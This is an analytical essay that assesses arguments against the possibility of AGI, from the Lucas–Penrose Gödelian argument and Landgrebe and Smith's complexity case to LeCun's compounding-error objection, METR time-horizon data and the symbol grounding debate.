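Lucas also assumed that a machine's statements are the theorems of a formal system. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes him as holding that it is "of the essence of being a machine" to be a concrete instance of such a system. That fairly describes a computer's circuits, which follow exact rules, but not the statements the computer produces. A language model running on hardware that never makes an arithmetical error can still give a user the wrong answer to 17 × 24, such as 418, and may give the next user a different one.

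Gödel's theorem does not stop such a program from asserting G, because the theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove its Gödel sentence, and the model's assertions are not consistent. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, but a program that contradicts itself about multiplication need not assert every statement. Like people, it can be wrong about some things and useful for others. Turing made a similar point in 1947, observing that theorems of this kind limit machines that never make mistakes but do not establish how intelligent a machine could be if it sometimes made them.

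A defender could restrict the argument to an ideal machine that asserts only what it can prove. But then the comparison should be with an ideal person who does the same, which again raises the question of how she knows that she is consistent.

### Penrose's later version

Penrose made the argument famous in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he tried a version that does not require anyone to inspect a machine and judge it consistent. Suppose a mathematician believes "I am F", where F is a formal system that captures every method she regards as beyond doubt. She trusts those methods, so she concludes that everything F proves is true. Adding the statement "I am F" to F gives a larger system, F′, and on her supposition everything F′ proves is also true. F′ is therefore consistent, which means that its Gödel sentence is true and F′ does not prove it. But she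 has just established that sentence by methods she regards as beyond doubt, using only the supposition that she is F, so F′ should prove it. From this contradiction, Penrose concludes that she is not F.

However, the contradiction may have nothing to do with F. Consider the sentence "This mathematician will never establish this sentence beyond doubt". If she did establish it, it would be false. Suppose she is certain that her methods never establish anything false. She can then infer that she will never establish the sentence. That is what the sentence says, so she has established it. This is the same sort of contradiction, but it involves no machine. The natural response is to give up her certainty that her own methods are sound, which Penrose's version needs as much as Lucas's did. Penrose's version also doesn't apply if the mathematician is F but has no reason to think so.

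Penrose then looked for a physical process in the brain that no computer could reproduce. He suggested the collapse of the quantum wave function, in which a particle with several possible positions takes on a single one. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed the idea into a theory of consciousness. Most known physical laws are computable, so the proposal requires new physics. Penrose's main reason for expecting new physics was the Gödelian argument.

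Logicians and philosophers widely agree that the argument fails, though they disagree about where. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that if it worked, nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being, even in principle. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. Someone unsurprised that such problems exist can accept his theorems and still think that the mind is a machine.

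Recent work mostly treats Gödel's results as limits that people and machines may share. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) studies such limits in AI systems and expressly does not claim that they separate machines from people. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) claims that arithmetic can verify its own consistency, if consistency means what the mathematician David Hilbert meant by it. A system would need a proof procedure showing, for each of its actual derivations, that it does not end in a contradiction. It would not have to prove the single sentence that Gödel showed it cannot prove. The machine in Lucas's argument could then verify its own consistency. The case against Lucas holds up without this claim, which depends on a revised account of what a proof of consistency has to achieve.

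### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Unlike Penrose's argument, theirs doesn't depend on new physics. They hold that the brain obeys the known laws of physics, but that nobody can use those laws to calculate what a brain will do. Here is a somewhat simplified version of the argument in their 2022 book.

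1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and nervous system) in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
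6. So an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith define AGI as a system that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes about as well as people do with problems in the world around them. They distinguish complex systems from what they call logic systems, whose behaviour can be captured in explicit equations. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features by which they recognise a complex system. It changes its own parts and boundaries over time, its parts interact in ways that depend on their kind, several physical forces act in it together, and an outside supply of energy keeps it from settling down. Its behaviour also depends on context, is chaotic (tiny differences at the start become large ones later) and is non-ergodic.

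Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" in the strictest sense. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and to a program that solves Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. They say that overcoming the obstacle would require mathematical discoveries more far-reaching than the differential calculus.

In an earlier version of the argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that an AGI would have to emulate dialogue, and that no program can do this because no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue. GPT-4.5 has since passed for human in text chats. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, hold that machines can partially emulate a complex system, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. A five-minute chat might count as partial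 emulation. But if partial emulation can go that far, Landgrebe and Smith have to explain how much of a person a machine must emulate to count as intelligent, and why no machine can emulate that much.

### What ergodicity is

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, published a year after the book's second edition, call the lack of ergodicity the formal core of their case. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means that

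(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞.

The left-hand side is the average of X along a single history of length T, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. Dice behave this way. Rolling one die a thousand times and rolling a thousand dice once will both give an average close to 3.5.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with $100, and each round multiplies her money by 1.5 if a coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth over all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail, in either order, ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she started with, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

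After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. She would need at least 56 heads to come out ahead, which happens to about 14% of players. A few huge winners pull up the average, so a typical player can learn very little from it about her own future.

The argument also applies to machine learning, because training relies on averages too. A developer adjusts a model until its average error on a set of examples is low, and uses that figure to estimate its average error on new cases. The estimate is reliable only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. A difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift. Landgrebe and Smith claim that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution always shifts and no sample of past behaviour is adequate.

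Saba (2022), in a favourable review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that shares the book's title, gives the example of self-driving cars. However much traffic data engineers collect to train them, the cars will change the traffic once enough of them are on the road, and the rules they learned may no longer apply.

### What does not follow from non-ergodicity

The gamble is non-ergodic, but two multipliers and a fair coin describe it completely. A program could work these out from the records of a few thousand rounds and then calculate the chance of any result after any number of rounds. The 14% figure comes from the same calculation. Past data are enough to learn everything a gambler could know about the future, because the coin and the multipliers stay the same even as the players' fortunes diverge. A process can therefore be non-ergodic without any distribution shift, and the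 argument needs distribution shift.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this. They warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack the regular, recurrent patterns that make the gamble easy to model. But then their argument depends on irregularity, which comes in degrees. People sleep at night and mostly obey the grammar of their language, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models capture most of the grammar. We need evidence about people, rather than a definition of ergodicity, to determine how much of the rest of their behaviour is regular enough to learn.

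A system can also succeed without a guarantee that it will. When the data distribution shifts, a low training error no longer guarantees a low error later. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no guarantee of driving safely in Naples, but most people in that position do.

### Two arguments from theory, and their answers

Landgrebe and Smith reply to two theoretical arguments for the possibility of AGI. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. Under the theorem, a network with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer is large enough. The argument is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can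 represent it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. They add that the theorem assumes a stable function to approximate and covers only a bounded range of inputs, whereas real situations keep changing. Their point about training is right, so the theorem alone does not prove that AGI can be built. Their objection about stability is weaker, because a fixed function can produce changing behaviour if recent events are among its inputs. For example, following the fixed rule "do what the locals do" leads to different behaviour in different countries.

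The other argument uses the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. The original Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer) could calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical counterpart, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, then a computer could simulate a brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous contest entry, raised this argument against the book and concluded that the book bases strong conclusions on "strong but leaky propositions".

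Landgrebe and Smith have three answers:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved.
- A simulation needs the equations and the starting state of the system. For a brain that means roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Simulability in principle does not supply the model.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it would not predict what happens in an open environment.

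The answer about the missing model is the best of the three. The *Astral Codex Ten* reviewer is unconvinced by the book but gives a striking example in its favour. Biologists have mapped all the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still cannot model its behaviour. Anyone who argues that simulated brains are likely because brains exist has to account for this failure.

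But this answer also changes the claim. Landgrebe and Smith say they do not think a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known, and they describe the models as unobtainable "in practice". In 2022 they had said that the solution could not be found for *a priori* mathematical reasons, not because of any shortcoming in data, hardware or human brains. Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable gives a reason of that kind, because it derives a contradiction from assuming that a solution exists. Nobody has derived a contradiction from assuming that someone has a good enough model of a brain, so the obstacle Landgrebe and Smith describe is a practical one, though perhaps permanent.

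Their answer about the single path is mistaken because the simulation has to reproduce the brain's responses, not forecast its environment. A living brain is also one path of a non-ergodic system, and its owner cannot forecast an open environment either. An exact simulation of a competent plumber's brain would not predict next year's floods, but given suitable inputs and a body to control, it would respond to a burst pipe as the plumber would.

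### Whether anyone needs a model of the brain

Much of the published criticism concerns the premise that engineers must emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes simulating a behaviour (getting the same outputs from the same inputs by any method) from emulating it (doing it in the same way). He thinks AI needs only to simulate. Human intelligence also covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. Self-driving cars, for instance, need only have fewer serious accidents than people do.

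Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say an engineer can build a device to meet a requirement only with a model that predicts how the device will behave, and that no such model is available for intelligence at any level of exactness. Yet developers of language models work without one. They train a network, test what it can do and train it again, and they often cannot predict which abilities the next version will have. Saba, who calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI, also objects that people can build things they cannot model, such as a program that rewrites itself as it runs. He also thinks somebody might one day discover the missing mathematics.

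Simon makes a related distinction between modelling a particular thing and modelling a kind of thing. No one can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Digital immortality would require a machine that copies one person's brain, but AGI requires only a machine that is intelligent, and not everything intelligent is as complex as a person.

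He also doubts that useful approximations are as scarce as the book claims. The motion of three bodies under gravity has no general exact solution, yet NASA hit one asteroid with a spacecraft and brought back a sample from another. This shows that engineers can sometimes control a system without solving its equations exactly, but asteroids are far simpler than brains, so it doesn't show that a brain can be usefully approximated.

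Rapaport finds a problem in the definition of a complex system too. At one point the book describes such systems as ones that nobody can model well enough to make predictions that technology could rely on. On that definition, the premise that nobody can model complex systems is trivially true, and the argument depends on whether the brain is complex. To show that it is, Landgrebe and Smith would need independent grounds for saying that nobody can model it, which is the conclusion they set out to prove. They can avoid this circularity by defining complex systems by their list of seven features, but they would then have to prove that no model could handle a system with those features. Rapaport thinks they show only that no *known* type of model can. Landgrebe and Smith say they are confident that the same reasons will apply to types nobody has invented yet.

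### Why brains would cope and computers would not

People also meet situations unlike any they have met before. If distribution shift makes every system that learns from the past fail, people should fail too. Landgrebe and Smith say they don't, because the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. But they are materialists and believe the brain obeys ordinary physical laws, so they need to identify something in the brain that lets it cope and that no computer could have.

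Evolution may explain how brains handle new situations, since it shaped them over hundreds of millions of years of changing environments. But this amounts to a long period of learning from the past. If it prepared brains for situations that no ancestor had met, then past experience can prepare a system for new situations, and the argument from distribution shift does not hold for every system that learns from the past.

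The answer might be that only a complex system can deal with other complex systems. Simon replies that software can also have the listed features. He points to Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules for switching squares on and off produce endlessly varied patterns, and to neural networks during training, which are non-ergodic because they get stuck in one region of their possible settings. Landgrebe and Smith regard these as logic systems whose output merely resembles that of a complex system. They may be right about the Game of Life, but an argument about performance depends on output. A machine that responded to new situations as well as a person does would meet the part of their own definition of AGI that concerns coping, whatever kind of system it was.

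Simon also asks how well people cope. Nobody deals with a hurricane by having an adequate model of it, and the best tools available are imperfect computer models. Either rough approximations are enough for coping, in which case a machine can use them too, or people do not cope either.

Landgrebe and Smith argue in a recent paper that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They spend several pages on flaws in benchmarks, including leaked test questions, but concede that faults in particular tests cannot establish their thesis. They also acknowledge that models continue to make measurable, though more modest, progress on tests designed to prevent leaks.

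They do make one prediction whose failure could count against them. They expect machines to fail tests that developers keep out of training and continually renew, because in their view a machine cannot handle a sequence of tokens that its training data did not contain. Taken literally, that is already false, since almost any long paragraph a user types appears nowhere in the training data, and models routinely give sensible answers. The prediction is more interesting if it concerns new kinds of problem and not just new wording, because it is then a claim about performance that experiments can test.

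## The case that present methods will stall

Some researchers share Landgrebe and Smith's low expectations of language models but, unlike them, think a computer could be generally intelligent. They think nobody will build one by scaling, that is, by training the same kind of network with more data and computing power.

The best-known evidence that this view is common is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, published in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed (AAAI, 2025).

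The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked or studied mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. They chose which topics to answer questions on, with about 55% answering those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of far fewer than 475 people. Respondents could also have interpreted the question differently. Training by reward on problems with checkable answers was fairly new in early 2025, so one respondent could have counted it as a current approach and another as the kind of change that AGI would need.

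Yann LeCun is the most prominent of these sceptics. He left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs, and was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He thinks they are useful and have a market, but in Gamble's *AI for the Real World* he answered "Absolutely no" to the idea that they would lead to human-level intelligence. Brown University (2026) quotes him as calling the industry's bet on them "complete BS". AMI Labs has raised over a billion dollars to build an alternative, and the companies he criticises have invested far more in language models, so both sides have a financial stake in the question.

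LeCun's alternative is a system that uses a world model to plan its actions. He doubts that the method used for text can produce such a model. A language model can give every possible next token a probability, but there is no finite list of things that might happen next in a video. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he says that twenty years of attempts to predict video pixel by pixel have failed to produce an understanding of physics. Developers can turn video into tokens, which makes the list finite but loses some detail. LeCun's objection is therefore strongest where the lost detail matters, as it might for a robot threading a needle.

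### Approximation and general intelligence

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to what people infer from test scores. Their letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), answers the claim by Chen and colleagues that language models already have general intelligence. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. It cites Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments.

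High scores may not show this, because developers increasingly train models on the tests or on synthetic data that closely resembles them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical AI in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, but became unstable when the inputs changed slightly. A model that gives the right diagnosis without the relevant information must be relying on something else, such as a pattern in the questions.

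They also argue that different processes can produce the same output. In one experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, and their final classifications often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

This is a real weakness, but the researchers found it by comparing behaviour, and developers could try to train it away. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, concerns only which goals a system achieves, not how. By that definition, a statistical approximation that achieved its goals in as many environments as a person does would be intelligent. So Quattrociocchi and colleagues show that test scores are weak evidence of general intelligence, but not that approximation must fall short of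 it.

Some of their evidence about performance is also old or indirect. The two studies they cite to show how few workplace tasks AI can reliably do are from 2023. Their figure for AI's economic effect, a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, is a forecast. They also say that language models struggle with long chains of reasoning, and LeCun has an argument for why they should.

### The argument from compounding error

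Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text token by token. LeCun pictures the correct answers to a question as a branching tree. At each token, the model has some probability *e* of leaving the tree, and if it leaves, the answer is wrong. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate per token, e, is 1%, the model gets through 100 tokens without an error about 37% of the time, and through 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. The chance of success falls to half at about 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens when e is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%.

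The formula on the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* comes with the condition "assuming independence of errors". LeCun also wrote in a series of posts, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem. He thought the solution was to stop generating text autoregressively.

The objection is that a real model is always slightly off at each step as it generates text, and that these small errors accumulate. It is not about what a next-token predictor can represent. As *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains, the probability of any text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Some next-token predictor could therefore match any distribution of texts, including one that contained only correct answers.

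Even if all of LeCun's assumptions hold, the formula sets no maximum length. Halving e doubles the length a model can manage at a given success rate. To complete 10,000 tokens half the time, a model needs an error rate of about 0.007% per token, which is difficult but not impossible. Under the formula, progress will stall only if e stops falling, and LeCun would need a separate argument that e will stop falling.

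### When errors can be undone

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

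The assumption of a constant error rate matters more than the assumption of independence. If e is the chance of leaving the tree at a given token when the answer has been correct so far, multiplying the chances of staying in the tree gives the probability that the whole answer is correct, whether or not errors are independent. That probability falls exponentially with length because e is the same at every token. If e were instead 1% divided by the token's position (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on), a million-token answer would still be correct about 87% of the time.

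Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, give a reason to think the error rate varies between tokens. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. One of these key tokens might be a "not" or part of a factual claim, while most other tokens follow from grammar and the earlier text. If a model makes errors at 1% of key tokens and nowhere else, a 1,000-token answer with 90 key tokens has about a 40% chance of being correct. With a 1% error rate at every token, the chance would be 0.004%.

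That is a large improvement, but the chance of success still falls exponentially if key tokens remain 9% of the text. At 10,000 tokens, it would be about 0.01%. Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower decline by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. They admit that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

Repairing errors changes the result more. Suppose a system makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, a checker catches 95% of the mistakes, and the system redoes those steps. About 0.05% of steps then contain an undetected mistake, and a 500-step task succeeds about 78% of the time instead of less than 1%. But a 5,000-step task succeeds only 8% of the time, because the checker still misses the same share of mistakes.

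The exponential decline disappears if the system can also find mistakes later. Miranda describes a system that moves between on track and off track. If it goes off track on 1% of on-track steps and returns on 10% of off-track steps, it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long the task is. Programmers work somewhat like this, since a failed test today can reveal a bug from last week. Other mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

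There is evidence that language models can recover from errors. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model solved each problem several times and gave the most common answer. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 17.9 percentage points with no further training. The method helps when the attempts go wrong in different ways, but not when the model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake every time. Writing out working steps also makes an answer longer and often more accurate. A reply in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that this contradicts the idea that the chance of error always rises with length.

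Errors can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of this, in which mistakes stay in the text and mislead later steps. If each step raised the failure rate by 1%, the rate would be about 2.7 times as high by the hundredth step, but nobody has fitted this model to data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses how the quality of long outputs declines, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and the ability in dispute is correcting such errors. Whether errors compound in practice has to be measured. Miranda proposes a test with a proof checker but reports no results.

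### Testing the argument on long tasks

The research organisation METR has the most relevant data. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks it should complete 80% of the time. METR estimates both from over a hundred software tasks.

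If a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, and its 50% horizon, h, is the half-life. The success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h). This equals 80% when t is about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | 80% horizon in METR's estimate | Ratio of METR's 80% to 50% horizon |
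|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | At most 0.19 |

Both ratios are well below 0.32. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would succeed on about 94% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's estimate is 80%. Compared with the constant-rate prediction, the models do worse on short tasks and should do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord first proposed the constant rate for AI agents, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he now thinks the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task.

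This counts against the simple form of LeCun's argument, but it does not show that agents correct their mistakes. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of 16 hours, with a constant failure rate within each group. For the whole set, the 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The overall failure rate falls because the agents still on track after several hours are mostly those with the easier kind of task.

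Whether to split a long plan among several agents depends on why the failure rate falls over time. The forum post *On economics of A(S)I agents* argues against splitting, because each new agent starts again at the high early failure rate. That would be true if an agent became more reliable as it worked. But if the agents that get past the early period simply have easier tasks, a new agent could take over one of those tasks without a higher risk of failure.

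METR's method adds uncertainty too. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR fits a curve for the probability of success against the logarithm of human working time. The 50% and 80% horizons both come from that curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on METR's newer suite.

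The uncertainty is greatest for the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that the newer suite, which it introduced, has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so Mythos Preview has only a lower bound. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the results have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert notes that, as of 6 October 2026, METR had logged no update to its page of horizons since 8 May.

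Even so, the figures make a stall before mid-2026 unlikely. Metavert gives Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours on the newer suite, and Mythos Preview's is more than three times as long. By LeCun's formula, that increase would require the error rate per unit of work to fall by more than two-thirds.

The stronger objection is still that the models are unreliable. An employer who can accept one failure in five could give Mythos Preview about three hours of this kind of work, rather than 16. If METR's curve holds at higher success rates, the 99% horizon is about four minutes. That figure is very rough, since a few faulty tasks would be enough to produce a 1% failure rate. These are also software tasks, and a model that completes them may do much worse on work where mistakes are harder to notice.

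### Learning from few examples

Language models also learn inefficiently, and this weakness may last. The Decoder reports LeCun's estimate that a model may train on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read.

A child learns from far fewer words than a language model does, but by LeCun's comparison the child takes in more bytes of data. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, in *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, reports his estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes of visual data per second. That comes to roughly 100 terabytes, while a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, has had about 60 terabytes.

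Counting bytes overstates how much the child has to learn from, because much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next. But the comparison suggests that models may need so much text partly because they have nothing else to learn from. If so, training on video might reduce the amount of text they need, which would support LeCun's proposal and count against the idea that machines are bound to learn inefficiently.

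Both estimates concern learning from scratch. An employer will care more about how many examples a trained model needs to learn a new task. If a user shows a language model three invoices in an unfamiliar format, it can often fill in the fourth without any change to its parameters. But the model may be drawing on thousands of similar formats in its training data, so this is only weak evidence that it can learn something new from three examples. Puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, which give a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, test this ability more directly.

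### Learning after deployment

People get better at a new job over the months after they start. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, so any improvement has to come from what it can read, such as the current conversation or notes it saved earlier. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI panel listed this inability to learn continuously among the basic shortcomings of current systems. The panel also said these systems lack the structured memory of past events that people have.

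Notes can make up for some of this. An agent that records which database holds the customer addresses will not have to look for it again. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as knowing from the tone of an email that a client is about to leave. Updating the parameters might capture such skills, but training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

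The forum post *Agent economics* argues that agents need a breakthrough in continual learning to do long tasks reliably, which some people expect in 5 to 20 years. It cites 50% horizons of roughly 2.5 to 5 hours for the best agents of 2025. Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours suggests that agents can improve a good deal without one.

But METR's tasks could not reveal this weakness even if it were severe. An agent starts each task from scratch, and most tasks take a human expert less than a few days. A better test would give a model and a new employee the same job for six months and compare how much each improved, since the model could be better on the first day and still be worse by the end.

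### What would have to change

LeCun founded a company to build intelligent machines, so he must think they are possible. In a May 2025 interview, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". This leaves open that a different design, or a language model with something added, could get there. He therefore disagrees with the people he criticises about how soon the limits will be overcome and how much of the present design will survive.

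The sceptics also disagree about what has to change. LeCun wants neural networks that learn from video and other sensory data. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2025) considers deep neural networks themselves a poor basis for AGI, which would also rule out LeCun's approach. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques, which apply explicit rules to explicit statements, would have to supply at least half of what human-level reasoning needs.

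These proposals are hard to test against each other while "present methods" remains vague. Suppose someone reaches human-level performance by 2030 by joining a language model to a world model trained on video. LeCun could say language models were a dead end without the world model, while his opponents could say language models only needed an addition. To avoid that dispute, a sceptic would have to say now which part of the design must be replaced, and what systems that keep it will still be unable to do in 2030.

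## Whether words need a direct link to the world

LeCun doubts language models partly because he doubts how much anything can learn from language. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) quotes LeCun and Browning's complaint that a language model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words". In 1990 Harnad made a similar complaint about programs that stored their knowledge as symbols and rules. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for.

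### Harnad's dictionary

In the first version of Harnad's dictionary example, an adult tries to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads her to more characters she can't read. Harnad thinks this would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because people have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, using their first language and some idea of what the writers were likely to write about. In the second version, the learner has no first language. Harnad thinks she could never find out what any of the characters mean, and he adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. The footnote now seems to apply to language models, because their training text is much closer to a whole literature than to a dictionary.

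Harnad's solution is to connect some words to things through the senses. Somebody who has seen horses can tell one horse from another using what he calls iconic representations, which are roughly copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. To recognise something as a horse, she also needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from mules, giraffes and everything else she might confuse them with. The word "horse" is the name of that category. If she has learned "stripes" in the same way, a friend can tell her that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The word "zebra" is then grounded through those two words, and she will be able to pick out the first zebra she meets.

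In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad calls the first kind of connection direct grounding and the kind that "zebra" has indirect grounding. Most people learn most of their vocabulary from other words, but Harnad argues that indirect grounding needs a starting stock of directly grounded words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats the dictionary as a network of words and examines how large that stock must be. A language model trained only on text has no such stock.

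Harnad limits the symbol grounding problem in two ways. It applies only to content words such as "cat", which refer to something, not to function words such as "if", which have only rules for their use. He also wrote in 1990 that it is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind. An engineer who gets all the performance she wants from ungrounded symbols has no reason to require that they mean anything.

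He did suspect that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. He blamed its absence for the blunders of his day's programs, which could answer questions about a scene yet not "know" that a telephone is still there after somebody hangs up and leaves the room.

### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a stronger claim about language models. They imagine two people, A and B, who send each other messages along an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and listens until it can predict how B will reply. Then it cuts B off and answers A itself. *To Dissect an Octopus* describes two situations supposed to expose the octopus. In one, A builds a coconut catapult, sends the instructions and asks what B thinks. In the other, an angry bear is chasing A, who has grabbed some sticks and wants advice.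 The octopus has never come across a coconut, a stick or a bear, so Bender and Koller expect it to have nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller's argument contains a claim about meaning and a prediction about performance. The claim is that learning to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because the training data contain only form (the words as marks or sounds). *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the proof convincing on some definitions of meaning but not on others. If meaning is a relation between language and something outside language, a system exposed only to language cannot learn it. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that Bender and Koller define understanding as connecting words with what speakers intend to communicate, so a system that handles only words fails to understand by definition.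 If that is right, the claim holds however well the system performs.

The prediction, as Chalmers quotes it, is that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect what it says to the world. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, explains that the octopus can fool people with replies based on the patterns it has seen, but that more complicated questions will expose it. So Bender and Koller predict failure when something new happens and a good answer depends on what the things involved are like, not at small talk or at any question whose answer resembles earlier messages.

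The phrase "sufficiently sensitive" makes this claim hard to refute, because whenever a system passes a test, somebody can say the test was not sensitive enough. The bear and catapult examples are more useful because they specify the test in advance.

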